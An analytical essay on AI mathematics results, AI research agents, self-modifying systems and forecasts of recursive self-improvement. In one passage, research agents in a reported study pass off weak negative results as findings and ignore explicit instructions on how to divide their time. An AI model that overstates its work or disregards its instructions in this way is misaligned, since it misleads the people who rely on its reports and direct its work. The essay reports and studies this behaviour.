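The strongest evidence that current systems can do something new comes from mathematics, because a model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs the main website about Erdős's problems, chose those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

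A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt, with at most $300 of computation, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other four models resolved none. Requiring Lean may understate the models' ability somewhat, since a model can find a correct argument but fail to formalise it.

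Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. That count includes solutions from Epoch AI's own attempts with larger budgets and from anyone else, with or without AI. Many came from a single release by OpenAI, so they were produced with a different model and under different conditions from the official runs.

Adamczewski and Bloom built the benchmark because announced solutions are hard to interpret. Developers publish their successes but not their failures, often leave out the cost, and seldom show how much a human guided the work. OpenAI's release of 6 October improved on this in some respects. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the success rate was roughly 9%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*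 reports that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent.

Mathematicians have not yet checked most of this work. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

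Even with a Lean proof, someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the paper and the Lean proof don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the solution.

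The same article describes three further claims from 26 October. OpenAI released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It withheld a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. The withheld proof adds little to the evidence until mathematicians outside the committee OpenAI chose can read it.

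Even if most of these results hold, a proof that is new to mathematicians isn't necessarily evidence that post-training created a new capability. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that a small change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem. Bloom nevertheless considers AI solutions to three well-studied Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture, a watershed. Combining known techniques can also be a new capability, as it was for the small models that learned to chain string functions. Whether post-training added that capability depends on whether the base model would have found the same combination within a feasible number of attempts.

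Developers could test this directly by giving the base model worked examples, the same tools and the same harness, then letting it make many attempts at problems the finished model has solved. Lean would reject the lucky guesses that complicated the comparisons on AIME. The test would be expensive, and a base model might fail because it can't operate the tools, but it would do much more than another announced solution to show whether training created the ability or elicited it.

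Some of the apparent progress may also come from asking better questions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, including the existence of a mathematical object called a nonsofic group. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a report that two earlier models, Sol and Fable, then proved the same result in their ordinary chat interfaces. If so, Astra's training didn't create the ability to prove it. But the earlier models had an advantage, because their users already knew the problem was within reach.

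The amount of computation also varies widely. OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents over 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, according to TechSpot, so the result depends on the search as well as on what the model learned in training.

### Research that no program can check

Frontier systems have a weaker record in the many parts of AI research that have no automatic check like Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for running experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

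The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. The researchers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions similar to the researchers' own, but tested them on small, hand-made or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings.

Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use, so a lack of resources wasn't the cause. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

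This pattern fits what the theory predicts about rewards. Reinforcement learning can readily improve the parts of research that a program can score, such as making code run, but it gets less reward signal when success means choosing a worthwhile question or abandoning a bad approach. The study doesn't test that explanation, and other causes are possible. Models may have trouble using their context well over long projects, and the agents ignored explicit instructions about how to divide their time.

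Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding harness and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes a poor harness a less likely explanation. However, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own way of answering the question. Two papers are also a very small sample, and the experiment didn't include Astra or the unreleased model behind the October proofs.

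## What slow progress would mean for forecasts of recursive self-improvement

AI agents can speed up AI research without being good at choosing research questions, since much of the work is writing code and running experiments. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires repeated speed-ups, with each better system helping to produce the next one sooner. Some forecasters think RSI could begin within a year or two, while others think it is much further off because models still learn so little after their developers finish training them.

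People also mean different things by "recursive self-improvement", which has caused a lot of confusion, according to a note published by METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up AI progress even if nobody adds researchers or computing power. Either can happen without the other, since a fully automated laboratory could slow down as good ideas became harder to find, while one that still employed people could keep speeding up for years.

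### Three loops

AI could help to improve AI in three ways, which depend to very different degrees on what models can learn after pre-training.

| Loop | How it works | What it needs from later learning |
|---|---|---|
| Research | AI speeds up the research that goes into newly trained models | Enough skill at research tasks, and good use of the material in the prompt |
| Self-training | A model trains on tasks and data that it makes itself | Fine-tuning that keeps adding ability round after round |
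| Deployment | A model in use learns from its own work | Lasting updates that it can apply to new problems without forgetting old skills |

Automated AI research is the route to self-improvement that depends least on what a model can learn after pre-training. A model that finds a better training method doesn't have to remember it, because the method goes into the code that trains its successor. Even if fine-tuning only elicited capabilities a model gained in pre-training, AI could still speed up progress by improving pre-training. Out-of-context reasoning would help a research agent connect facts without being prompted, but the agent can also write its reasoning down.

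If each round of fine-tuning in the self-training loop only makes existing solutions more reliable, without creating new capabilities, the gains stop once the model reliably solves every problem it could already sometimes solve. The experiments with invented functions suggest a way past this limit, because learning to solve short problems made it possible for models to start solving longer ones.

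The deployment loop depends most on continual learning. A model would have to retain what it learned over thousands of jobs and combine separate lessons, which is where models have done worst with facts added by fine-tuning. Slow progress on continual learning would therefore hold back this loop directly and the research loop only in part.

### Systems that change themselves

Several systems already improve parts of themselves. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, reports that an agent called AIDE² modified its own software for eight days without supervision and kept seven successive improvements. The later versions also did better on tasks the system hadn't seen. But nobody has shown that the last version is better than the first at finding further improvements, which the process would need to be recursive. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports that another system, ELITE,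 raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, from 60.0% to 85.6% through changes to the software around the model, not the model itself. A better harness raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 in much the same way.

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities reported that a model had edited its own weights. According to the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model was given its 27 billion weights, a set of graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. It could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

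The model withdrew its edit at the end of five of the eight reported sessions under this procedure. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains never accumulated. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. It shows that a model can sometimes make one useful change to itself, which is far short of making a series of changes that build on each other.

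In a related experiment at MIT, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such gains are hard to interpret. The small model may already have been able to solve many of those problems if prompted well, so the jump could be mostly elicitation rather than new capability. Finding out would require comparing pass@k before and after the edit.

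*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys this research and concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing updates. It finds no study that demonstrates reliably accelerating self-improvement. One obstacle is the cost of checking changes, which is 75% to 94% of the cost of self-improvement according to an estimate cited in 虎嗅网's later overview. If that estimate is right, making changes cheaper to generate would save little unless checking them also became cheaper.

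### The argument from slow progress

The best-known sceptical argument concerns learning on the job. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, makes it roughly as follows:

1. Most jobs require skills and context that people pick up while working.
2. Models can't learn this way, so developers train skills into them one at a time before release.
3. No set of skills chosen in advance can cover a whole job, because the tasks differ between workplaces and from one day to the next.
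4. An AI that can't learn as children do is very unlikely to work out how to build one that can.
5. So AI systems that could replace people at most work, including AI research, are not imminent.

Patel's example for the third premise is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her that this was a standard image classification problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel replies that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task. In his view, people are valuable because they can learn such tasks from a few comments and some experience.

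He also thinks the developers' spending supports his view. They pay for training environments that teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. He argues that they wouldn't pay for these if they expected a model to automate AI research soon and then learn everything else by itself.

This last point is weak, because developers also need revenue now, and a model that already knows Excel is easier to sell. Patel grants that it makes sense to teach common tools once rather than separately for each customer, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

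The third premise is persuasive for the biologist but less so for AI research. A developer has far more reason to build training loops for its own research than for one laboratory's slides, because the benefit is much larger, and it already has the code, the records of past experiments and the researchers to grade the results. Many parts of the work also produce a score within hours, but choosing what to work on doesn't, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at that part.

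The fourth premise is the most doubtful. A system can help find a learning method without having the ability the method produces, especially if it only has to implement and test ideas that people suggest. Patel argues mainly against the idea that a million automated researchers would solve the problem by themselves, but the research loop can start with much less than that.

### Whether a model can imitate learning

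Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who argues that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly, so an AI with human-level abilities should too. By this reasoning, if companies are adopting today's models slowly, the cause is probably something the models can't do.

Another, more theoretical objection is that training a language model to imitate a learner doesn't give it the learner's ability to keep improving. Suppose a program learns a video game from scratch over a million rounds, changing its weights after each one, and researchers train a language model to predict its moves. The model might then play well at whatever level it had seen. But its own weights would be frozen, so to imitate the program's improvement it would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight changes using only the text in its context. On this view, no prompt could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5,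 and imitating human text can't give a model a person's capacity to spend twenty years becoming an expert.

This is a good reason to doubt that a longer context window will by itself replace continual learning. Most tests of memory measure only how well a model keeps track of information, which is easier than building a new way of thinking about a subject. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a current model can work out unfamiliar rules in context, but those games are short and have definite goals.

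The objection is weaker against self-improvement in general. Reinforcement learning changes the weights and is not imitation. In the research loop, developers also change the weights through ordinary training each time they build a new model. A model might therefore help produce a more expert successor in six months, even if it can't become an expert itself over twenty years.

### Lossy self-improvement

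Nathan Lambert objects to the research loop itself. He writes in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, that recursive self-improvement requires models to keep improving themselves, each model to produce a bigger improvement than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential, for three reasons.

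Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but leading researchers have to improve many things at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. He recalls that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of models, caused great excitement during his doctorate but never changed his work.

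He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar solutions. People will still decide who gets computing power, because no company will hand billions of dollars' worth of it to an unsupervised system.

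These frictions don't depend on continual learning. Lambert expects AI to make the industry very good at small improvements without producing the new paradigms that continual learning may require. If he is right, slow progress on continual learning would be both a result and a cause of a weak research loop.

His list is more useful for explaining why progress might fall short of an explosion than for predicting how fast it will be. A process that loses efficiency can still run two or three times as fast as before, and the limit on how many agents a person can direct will rise if agents learn to direct each other.

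### Notes, and the chance of a sudden advance

Lambert disagrees with Patel about memory. An Interconnects reader commenting on Lambert's reply observes that Patel means lasting changes to the weights, while Lambert means something closer to in-context learning. If context is enough for most work, a model could learn a job by writing notes and documentation to read in later sessions.

An agent's notes only have to last until a better model arrives, and the new model can read them too. If an agent reserved half of a 1-million-token context window for notes and added 2,500 tokens a day, the space would last 200 days, which is longer than the gap between many model releases. Developers could also reward models for writing notes that help later sessions and train each new model on selected records of its predecessor's work.

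Notes seem sufficient for facts about a company, such as where it keeps its files, but less so for skills that are hard to put into words. Still, much of what people learn in AI research ends up in code, results and written reports, so notes may replace more learning there than in a biology laboratory.

Learning in the weights could instead improve suddenly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that models already have enormous knowledge and large context windows, with nothing connecting the two. A method that moved experience from the context into the weights could therefore have large effects as soon as it worked. The essay's main example is Titans, a Google design with a memory module that updates its own weights when the model reads something surprising. A later design, Hope, lets almost all its weights change during use.

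Neither Titans nor Hope had been tested near commercial scale when the essay appeared. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest model built entirely on Hope had 1.3 billion. According to the essay, separate weights for each user would be expensive, so the first applications are likely to be updates that a provider computes once and shares among many users, or custom models for companies that can afford them.

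Patel expects continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning has since GPT-3 demonstrated it in 2020. He expects competitors to copy any breakthrough quickly, and he doubts that the millionth copy of an AI consultant would encounter much that the others had missed. On this view, even a successful deployment loop would have diminishing returns. But his argument applies better to one company's lead over its rivals than to the pace of the whole field, since a breakthrough that competitors copy would speed up their progress too.

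### How bottlenecks change the timing

A simple calculation shows what these disagreements could mean for timing. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements. Suppose that a new generation of models takes six months to develop and that each generation lets developers build the next one 1.5 times faster. The second then takes four months, the third 2.7 months, and so on. The total time for all of them is

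6 + 6/1.5 + 6/1.5² + … = 6 / (1 − 1/1.5) = 18 months

In practice, an endless series of generations can't fit into 18 months, so one of the assumptions has to fail before then, most likely the assumption that AI can shorten every part of the work. Training runs take time, experiments need computing power, and people may still have to judge the results. The table shows what happens if some of the six months is work that AI can't shorten at all.

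| Speed-up per generation | Months AI can't shorten | Time for the first five generations | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0 | 15.6 months | All generations fit within 18 months |
| 1.5 times | 1 | 18.0 months | The pace approaches one a month |
| 1.5 times | 3 | 22.8 months | The pace approaches one every three months |
| 1.1 times | 0 | 25.0 months | All generations fit within 66 months |
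| 1.1 times | 3 | 27.5 months | The pace approaches one every three months |

Slow progress on continual learning could add to the months that AI can't shorten, for example because people have to keep explaining a project to agents that don't remember it. Suppose this accounts for two of the three fixed months. It would delay developers by less than five months over the first five generations, but in the long run progress would be a third as fast. This kind of bottleneck therefore matters much more to a forecast of an intelligence explosion than to a forecast of the next two years.

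Forecasters can also learn little from the early generations about which case applies. With a speed-up of 1.5, the second generation takes four months if all the work speeds up and five months if only half does, and real release dates vary by more than that one-month difference.

The speed-up could also shrink as improvements become harder to find. The first generation might make development of the next 1.5 times faster, the second 1.25 times and the third 1.125 times. If the extra gain kept halving like this, development time would level off at about two and a half months per generation, even if no part of that time were fixed.

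### When feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out the general condition for acceleration to sustain itself. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level. By one simple measure, the computing power needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In their baseline model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

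a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency speeds up algorithmic progress, not counting the effect of better AI. It is below 1 if earlier discoveries make later ones hard enough to find. The second number, b, is the percentage by which a 1% gain in AI capability speeds up algorithmic progress, and c is the percentage by which a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability. If a were 0.4 and c were 0.5, for example, b would have to be more than 1.2.

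Studies of software and AI algorithms have found that *a* is too small on its own, so any sustained acceleration has to come from *b* and *c*. Either can fall if another input runs short. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, training and running the agents as inputs that could run short. They mention research "taste" as one reason people might remain necessary.

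AI might become very good at finding better algorithms without improving as much at other work. Recursive self-improvement could then be fast inside AI laboratories while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Narrow gains might also not be enough even inside laboratories, if models got better at optimising one kind of algorithm but not the others that progress requires. Both outcomes are plausible, given the evidence that reinforcement learning transfers only partly to new kinds of problem.

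To apply the condition, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been 9% per point. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would make research about four times as productive, and a 9% gain about 2.4 times. They find that the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out that it could soon pass 15%. They also stress that both the data and the model behind the calculation are very uncertain.

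### What the laboratories' measurements show

The most detailed measurements come from an 11-week investigation of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026. METR used Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, which included scores for unreleased internal models. The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

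If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was before. Anthropic achieved this speedup without any public sign that its models could retain skills from their daily work, which supports the view that the research loop can run without the deployment loop.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on open-ended work may have accelerated less.

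Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before a planned sale of shares to the public, and that METR has close ties to the industry. Both facts are good reasons to want the redacted evidence, though neither makes the estimate wrong.

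Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported much larger gains than the benchmark trend shows. On average, they said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if they were right, a bottleneck could explain the difference. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and doesn't affect the other half, the whole gets done only 1.8 times faster, and speeding up the first half further could never make the whole more than twice as fast. But the staff may also have overestimated their gains, and the newest model had been in use for only a small part of the year that METR measured. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

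The amount of code is another indirect measure. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if each line is as useful and concise as before, coding agents must have at least doubled researchers' effective output. He warns that some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and agents may well write longer code for the same task.

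Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In August 2026, the company didn't believe its models had reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July already had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, but an earlier claim that no sustained doubling had occurred is now out of date.

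OpenAI measures how often its agents finish research tasks without help. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) gives the figures from the company's report of 18 November.

| Tasks that would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

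OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which would alter the success rate even if the models stayed the same. The rate also varies by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at tasks that involved writing code for running models.

The report's account of where ideas come from is more relevant to Patel's and Lambert's doubts. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. They said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

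OpenAI also has an RSI Index, which combines scores on tasks such as debugging research systems and improving training recipes. According to 虎嗅网's September overview, GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%. OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks or the formula, so 57.9% doesn't mean the model is 58% of the way to recursive self-improvement.

These findings are compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but compute was still growing, and self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate also predates METR's results, and a doubled pace suggests that the return on each point of capability may now be higher than 9%.

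### What forecasters expect

The METR report led many forecasters to expect faster progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The pace is also several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario well known for describing very rapid progress. By contrast, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Spending on reinforcement learning could grow very quickly while its share was small, but after that only about as fast as the total computing budget.

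| Source | Forecast | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning may take 5 to 10 more years, and AGI a decade or two | AGI means automating 95% of knowledge work completely |
| *METR Time Horizons* | AGI in about three years (median) | The pace at the time, with a slowdown expected |
| Interconnects | A few years of useful but lossy self-improvement, with no fast takeoff | The human and technical frictions persist |
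| OpenAI, in The Indian Express | An AI researcher by March 2028 | This is a company's target |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Full RSI possibly in less than a year | A naive extrapolation of METR's trend |

These forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest because they concern different events. An AI that works as a researcher could exist in 2028 even if AI that can learn any job as a person does is still years away. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) also has no agreed definition, and Patel's is demanding. The extrapolation to full RSI is the least reliable because it assumes that the speed-up will keep growing. The generation-time calculation shows that a year or so of data is little help in predicting where the speed-up will level off.

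Statements by executives add little to these forecasts. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", as quoted in therandomarchivist's *2027*. His remark is consistent with any speed-up from slight to explosive.

### What would change the forecasts

The most informative evidence would be progress that keeps accelerating after growth in computing power and staff numbers slows. Laboratories could approximate this test by reporting quarterly gains in algorithmic efficiency alongside their spending on people, experiments and agents. Cunningham and colleagues ask for these figures. A return well over 15% per index point would be a strong reason to expect rapid self-improvement, while a return that stayed near 9% for another year would be a reason to expect less.

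Forecasters would also have more reason to expect recursive self-improvement if post-training researchers began to credit models with central ideas, or if an agent that had improved itself was measurably better at making the next improvement. They would have less reason to expect it if agents' success rates stalled on a fixed set of research tasks, or if staff kept reporting larger productivity gains while the pace of progress stayed the same, which is the pattern a bottleneck would produce.

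News about continual learning should change forecasts of the deployment loop a great deal and forecasts of the research loop less. Forecasts of the research loop should change more if an agent learns enough during a months-long project to recognise a bad approach and abandon it, because research agents have failed at this. If AI research keeps speeding up for another year while models still retain little from one project to the next, it will be hard to argue that rapid progress depends on models learning on the job.
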